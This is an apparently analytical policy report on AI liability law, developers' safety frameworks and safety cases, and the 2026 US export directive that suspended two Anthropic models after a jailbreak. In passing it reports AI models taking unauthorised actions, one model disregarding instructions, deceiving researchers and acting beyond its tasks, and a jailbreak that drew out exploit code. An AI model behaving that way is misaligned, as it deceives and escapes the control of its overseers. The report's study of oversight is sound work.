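| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
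| Damages | The Attorney General could recover them, including punitive damages | No provision |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Ability to trace harm to the model | Reasonable care required | Not required |

If the grid developer had promised only light testing in its safety framework and had done that testing, it would owe nothing under SB 53. The victims could still sue for negligence, and another Californian law, AB 316, would help them a little. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained the bill as a response to concerns that AI might strain existing liability law. AB 316 creates no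 new duty, and the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack.

### Two European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability directives, only one of which was adopted. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the victim proved fault, and a link between that fault and the system's output was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed the link. This would have made causation easier to establish, but the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

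The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The proposal had already stalled before the announcement, and some governments and companies thought it unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the other directive. The withdrawal may therefore not have been a concession to Washington, although it looks like one because the announcement came on the day Vance criticised excessive regulation at the Paris summit.

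The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so it did not yet apply on 6 December. Models already on the market generally remain under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software counts as a product.

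Under the new rules, the family of a patient who died in the blackout could sue the developer without proving carelessness. They would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the death. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability.

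The family might still lose. A product isn't defective just because a criminal uses it, and courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a hacker is defective. The developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The grid operator and the factories that lost production would have to rely on other law, so much of the $2 billion would fall outside the directive. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

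### Bills to shield developers

Since 2025, some American legislators have tried to reduce developers' liability in return for transparency or outside checks. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about those systems. It would not protect them from lawsuits over a criminal's attack on a power grid.

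More surprisingly, California's SB 813 had the support of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield, who had all helped write the 2024 paper. In an open letter published by Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, they backed a voluntary scheme in which private expert bodies would set safety standards and developers that joined would receive "certain legal protections". At the time, the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

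That immunity is hard to reconcile with the paper's request, although the scientists may have thought that good outside standards would prevent more harm than lawsuits. Legislators soon weakened it to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Under this version, the blackout's victims could still win by proving that the developer was careless. The version the legislature passed in 2026 relies on independent verification organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

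Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have given developers the broadest protection from lawsuits in return for voluntary safety measures. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

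The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct by the model that had "no meaningful human intervention" and would be a crime if a human did it. Assuming the blackout caused $1 billion in property damage, the shield would protect the developer if the model had attacked the grid on its own, but probably not if the attacker had directed it throughout. The bill would therefore have removed liability for carelessness with powerful systems whose behaviour their developers cannot predict, the case the scientists had singled out.

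OpenAI supported SB 3444 and was opposed by Anthropic, which called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI later disavowed the liability shield and endorsed the stronger SB 315 (Transformer, *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the day after it passed SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*).

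### Bills to extend liability

SB 315 does not let individuals sue under it either. They can still bring ordinary negligence or product claims, so the title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* is too broad. The bill's February version, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death, according to Munis.

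Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. A company that substantially changed a system would be liable as if it were the developer. The bill went to a Senate committee in February. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

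In Congress, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle a question American courts have left open by classifying AI systems as products under federal law, and it would let individuals and attorneys general sue over defects. After the 2026 elections, Democrats were preparing bills that may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

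### Scores

Negligence law already applies to developers, but the scientists asked regulators to clarify existing law, so its existence alone does not meet the request. Only measures that clarify or extend existing law count toward the scores. SB 1047 would have been a close match, but it never took effect, so it does not count. The AI Liability Directive was withdrawn and does not count either.

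| | Main measure | Adoption score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 316 | Binding and in force | Partial: removes one defence but creates no duty |
| New York | Liability proposals | Pending | Partial |
| Illinois | AI Product Liability Act | Pending | Partial: depends on proving a defect, inadequate warnings or a broken warranty |
| European Union | Revised Product Liability Directive | Pending until 9 December 2026 | Partial: covers individuals' losses only |
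| United States, federal | AI LEAD Act | Pending | Partial: depends largely on proving a defect |

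## Developers' if-then commitments and safety cases

Bengio, Song and colleagues asked major AI companies to make detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, until regulation was complete. Regulators could then base industry-wide rules on the best of them. Most leading companies now publish a safety framework that contains some if-then commitments, but in February 2026 the best-known framework dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors do.

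### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how a commitment works in practice. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its commitment on ordinary chemical and biological weapons has three steps:

1. **Threshold.** A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage.
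2. **Test.** Staff run evaluations, gather other evidence and set out their conclusions in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.
3. **Safeguard.** Anthropic maintains or improves a set of protections called ASL-3. They include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and security controls.

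Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

The second step is the least specific. Anthropic named some tests in advance in its 2023 policy, but dropped that approach in October 2024 because fixed tests can miss new dangers and go out of date. It now admits it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle the question. That fairly reflects the state of the science, but a company that chooses its tests after building a model can choose lenient ones, and outsiders cannot easily prove that it has.

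Safeguards are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the results of bounties offered between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the goal and the standard for judging it beforehand.

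### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its first if-then policy on 19 September 2023, five weeks before the first version of the scientists' paper. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The scientists were therefore asking the rest of the industry to adopt a practice that a few companies had already begun, and asking outsiders to scrutinise it.

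On 21 May 2024, the day after the *Science* version came out, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

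In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks. The eight that had not included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and three Chinese companies. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

### Five frameworks compared

The table sets Anthropic's July 2026 policy beside the frameworks that four competitors published in 2025.

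| | Thresholds | When it would stop | Outside review | If competitors do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Its stricter recommendations apply only if others follow them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | No release at "High" without safeguards; no further development at "Critical" without them | Optional | May relax its requirements, after saying so publicly |
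| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research | No release until an internal body approves a safety case | Optional | Some measures may depend on wider adoption |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | No release at "High"; stops development at "Critical" | Consults experts, no audit | Counts only dangers that its model would uniquely make possible |
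| xAI, August 2025 | Rates of answering forbidden questions and of lying | No clear rule on development | Optional | No explicit clause |

xAI's framework has the most exact numbers and some of the weakest demands. It requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a standard honesty test, so a model that lied in 49% of them would pass. Its limit on answering forbidden questions, fewer than 1 in 20, measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model could do without them. The scientists wanted the discovery of a dangerous ability to trigger a safeguard, and xAI's numbers leave out that first step.

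Meta's test has a different weakness. If three companies each have a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, none of the models uniquely makes the attack possible, because the attacker could use either of the others. Each company could therefore release its model under a test like Meta's.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced it with a list of measures Anthropic expects to take whatever others do, and a stricter list it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

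Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that cross the policy's threshold for automated research:

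- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic may then go ahead even if it considers the industry's overall risk high, by arguing that its own models add relatively little to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must approve if that argument is important to the decision. This allowance is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company whose competitors are worse.

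Anthropic employees and outside observers disagreed about whether the rewritten policy broke the company's earlier commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that staff had never described it as depending on other companies. Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

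The critics are more convincing about the size of the change. A right to amend a promise gives a company less freedom than a condition written into it, because the company must amend openly and accept the criticism, as Anthropic did. The episode also supports the scientists' view that voluntary commitments should only be a bridge to regulation, since a law could bind all the competitors at once and so remove Anthropic's reason for the change.

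### Other revisions

The rewrite also strengthened some parts of the policy. It introduced the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and a public roadmap of safety goals. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a published report, but it now has to give the full text to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance were previously entitled to it.

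Several earlier changes loosened the policy shortly before it would have applied. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it announced that Claude Opus 4 would need that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

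In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The scientists had named large-scale persuasion among the capabilities auditors should look for. OpenAI also added its clause about competitors that year. To use the clause, it must confirm that the danger has changed, say publicly that it is relaxing a requirement, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

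### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's policy had its hardest test so far in November 2026. One way to cross the policy's automated-research threshold is for AI progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly result from automation, not just from more staff or computing power.

Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the scaleup is

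3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the scaleup becomes

9 × 9 = 81,

not 18. Making every researcher twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

On 5 November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

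Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

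The determination did not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop, so it had fewer automatic consequences than a reader of the 2023 policy would have expected. Any delay is up to Anthropic unless it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or can show that every close competitor has contained catastrophic risk. Amodei wrote that month that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly meet the first condition. It would also struggle to meet the second.

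### Pauses outside the frameworks

Anthropic has delayed its work several times. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the company disclosed in September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation, making it the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that staff the company had moved to security work could return to their old jobs only after their teams had met set criteria.

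On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. If Anthropic were four months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

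In a comparable decision, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that in those tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. It also describes the model as a major improvement at working without human help, so shelving it probably had a commercial cost. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

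These decisions are the strongest signs that safety findings can change what companies do, but if-then commitments had little to do with them. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for weapons, hacking and self-improvement, but not for deceiving researchers, so nobody could have predicted the decision from it. Anthropic said its six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Outsiders can't hold a company to a standard it applies at its own discretion, and the company may decide differently under its next chief executive or after its next funding round.

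Developers have a mixed record of keeping their published commitments. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and added the corresponding safeguards, though it had no definite proof that the model had reached that level. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses under the company's first policy, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is more serious because such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

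Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether a company kept its promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods.

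On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is right, because a model that helps build its successors can do harm without reaching a customer. OpenAI's 2025 framework is weaker on this point, since its "High" level mainly restricts release. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

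### Safety cases

An if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody finds a danger, while a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start. Bengio, Song and colleagues borrowed the idea of safety cases from aviation, medical devices and defence software. They wanted developers to make falsifiable claims, support them with evidence, list hazards and their remedies, and demonstrate that the system would not cross certain red lines. They noted that the burden is light for weak systems, because a developer can show that the model is incapable of serious harm.

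Anthropic has come closest to publishing a safety case. In February 2026 it released a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the threshold requiring such a report, but said that ruling this out had become more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers more models and divides its argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 6 is that the company's precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if claim 3 were wrong. Critics can therefore dispute one claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. The report also includes a review by Claude, which has limited value as a check because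 the models being assessed are Claude models.

The claims use words where a regulator might want numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means that the precautions would work 60% of the time. The remaining risk would be

0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8%.

The scientists expected governments to set the limit for judging whether 0.8% is acceptable. No government has set one, so Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

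METR has reviewed the August report in parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

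The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have employee-like access. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators, and wanted evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine. METR saw extensive private data for its work on automated research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could share its main conclusions on risk freely and disclose that redactions had occurred. Readers can't check most of METR's reasons, so they must still trust its judgement. METR has also examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

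Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, but the company has generally published summaries of its tests rather than the full argument. The long reports OpenAI publishes on its models' tests and safeguards contain much of the evidence for a safety case but no full argument that the overall risk is acceptable. Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable by the end of 2025.

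### Independent gradings

Two organisations graded these companies in 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries, such as whether a company sets a measurable limit on risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assessed conduct as well as documents. Eight experts graded each company on 35 indicators, and the institute converted the grades to a scale where an A is worth 4.

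| | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 22% | D (1.10) |
| xAI | 18% | D (1.17) |

SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best feature of every framework would score only 52%, so the low marks partly reflect practices that no company had adopted. In the Index, no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman systems.

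The two rankings agree on the leaders, although they rest on different evidence. The Index's panel included Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, who all co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the rankings are not wholly independent of the scientists. Both predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they reflect a firmer commitment to pause than the company now has.

Amodei believes companies can improve one another's standards without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic, after which those companies became more interested in it. This kind of influence may explain why frameworks and test reports spread quickly. It works less well for a promise to stop, which requires a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its own after competitors failed to match it.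 Amodei now wants legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development.

### Scores

| | If-then commitments | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary, partial: detailed and partly reviewed, but the duty to delay depends on competitors | Voluntary, partial: published and reviewed, but the company decides what is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Voluntary, partial: clear levels, but outside review is optional | Voluntary, nominal: evidence without a full argument |
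| Google DeepMind | Voluntary, partial: outside review is optional | Voluntary, partial: internal review, mostly unpublished |
| Meta | Voluntary, partial: counts only dangers unique to its model | Not attempted |
| xAI | Voluntary, nominal: no link from a dangerous ability to a safeguard | Not attempted |

California is rated "binding and in force" on if-then commitments because its law requires companies to follow their published frameworks. The match is partial because companies choose what the frameworks contain. New York and Illinois are rated "pending" on if-then commitments, also with a partial match. No American state requires a safety case. The European Union is rated "voluntary" with a partial match on both if-then commitments and safety cases, because signatories of its code of practice promise a framework and a report to the AI Office justifying each model's release. Britain is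 rated "voluntary" with a partial match on if-then commitments, through the Seoul agreement, and "not attempted" on compulsory safety cases.

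## Licensing, the power to halt, and security against theft

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back models in the autumn of 2026, but Bengio, Song and colleagues wanted governments to be able to make that decision too. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, they asked governments to be prepared to license development, halt development and deployment, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, mandate access controls, and require security that could withstand state-level hackers. These measures would last "until adequate protections are ready".

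In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, the closest any Western government has come to using the power to halt that scientists recommended. The government relied on export law, which Congress did not write for this purpose.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was released only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

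On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

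Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company wanted Congress to create that power, with a fair and open process.

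The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

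Anthropic later ran the same task on eight other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight, including Anthropic's own older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company has an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat the test.

### The easing and the end

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, a source told Reuters, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

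Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, its own staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

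Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the directive before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, made such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. But the government has published nothing that shows why this gap justified a worldwide suspension.

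### Whether export law covers a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends to a single company to tell it that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice. According to Just Security, the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve Lutnick's letter.

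The rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia. His letter covered almost every foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The rule would clearly apply if Anthropic gave Fable 5's weights to a German engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa. But if she asks the model to repair a program, she receives only an answer, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

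The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software, from which a skilled person can laboriously recover the original code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that existing law did not cover it. He thought the directive's legal basis was plausible on its face, but the narrower reading of the law is more convincing for ordinary users.

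The courts have had little chance to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to the models, asked a federal judge on 23 June to annul it, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to block.

### How far the directive meets the request

The directive worked within hours, a speed the scientists wanted, but it was otherwise a poor fit for their proposals. It restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. It even shut out some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem, a danger Rozenshtein had raised.

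The worldwide halt was also a side effect. A company that checked customers' passports at sign-up could have kept serving Americans, including any American criminal who wanted to attack a hospital. If other developers now add such checks, the next letter of this kind will cut off fewer customers.

The restrictions' short duration is a weaker objection than their lack of criteria, because the scientists wanted restrictions to end once protections were adequate, and these ended after Anthropic had improved its classifier. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick on 18 June what standards and evidence he had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and what would lead him to lift the controls. Their questions are nearly a list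 of what the missing statute should specify. Without published answers, other developers can't tell which results would lead the government to restrict their products.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The administration's later conduct did not legally contradict the order, because the clause only limits how officials may read one section of it, and Lutnick relied on a different law. But the administration departed from the policy stated in the clause within the month, and the Center for American Progress calls its conduct a stark contradiction of the order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal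 to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

### The European power to restrict or withdraw

The AI Act lets the European Commission order changes to a general-purpose model, restrict it or take it off the market. The Act allows this when the provider breaks its duties, or when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

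This power covers only the European market. If the Commission withdrew a model, people in Canada could still use it, and the developer could keep training a stronger one. The Act also does not require developers to get approval before release, so it does not create a licensing system.

| | The scientists' request | Directive of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops deployment | Yes | Yes, as a side effect of a nationality rule | Yes, within the EU |
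| Stops development | Yes | No | No |
| Trigger | Worrying capabilities | A reported jailbreak, with no published standard | A breach, or a substantiated systemic risk |
| Likely speed | Swift | Hours | Probably months |

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not let any official license a model or order a developer to stop. Several proposals in Congress would create a power to block or suspend unsafe models.

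### Access controls and autonomy

For four days, Lutnick's list of 26 June restricted an unusually capable model to users the government had chosen, which was roughly the kind of mandatory access control the scientists described. A government could abuse this discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, though no published rule would prevent it.

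Limits on autonomy have attracted less attention, although the scientists feared that companies and armies would hand important roles to AI just to keep up with competitors. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has restricted important decisions about people that are made entirely by machine, such as loan refusals. Britain relaxed its version in 2025 but kept a right to human intervention. These rules protect individuals and would not stop an operator from letting a model run a power grid. The AI Act comes closer to such a limit by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this requirement, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

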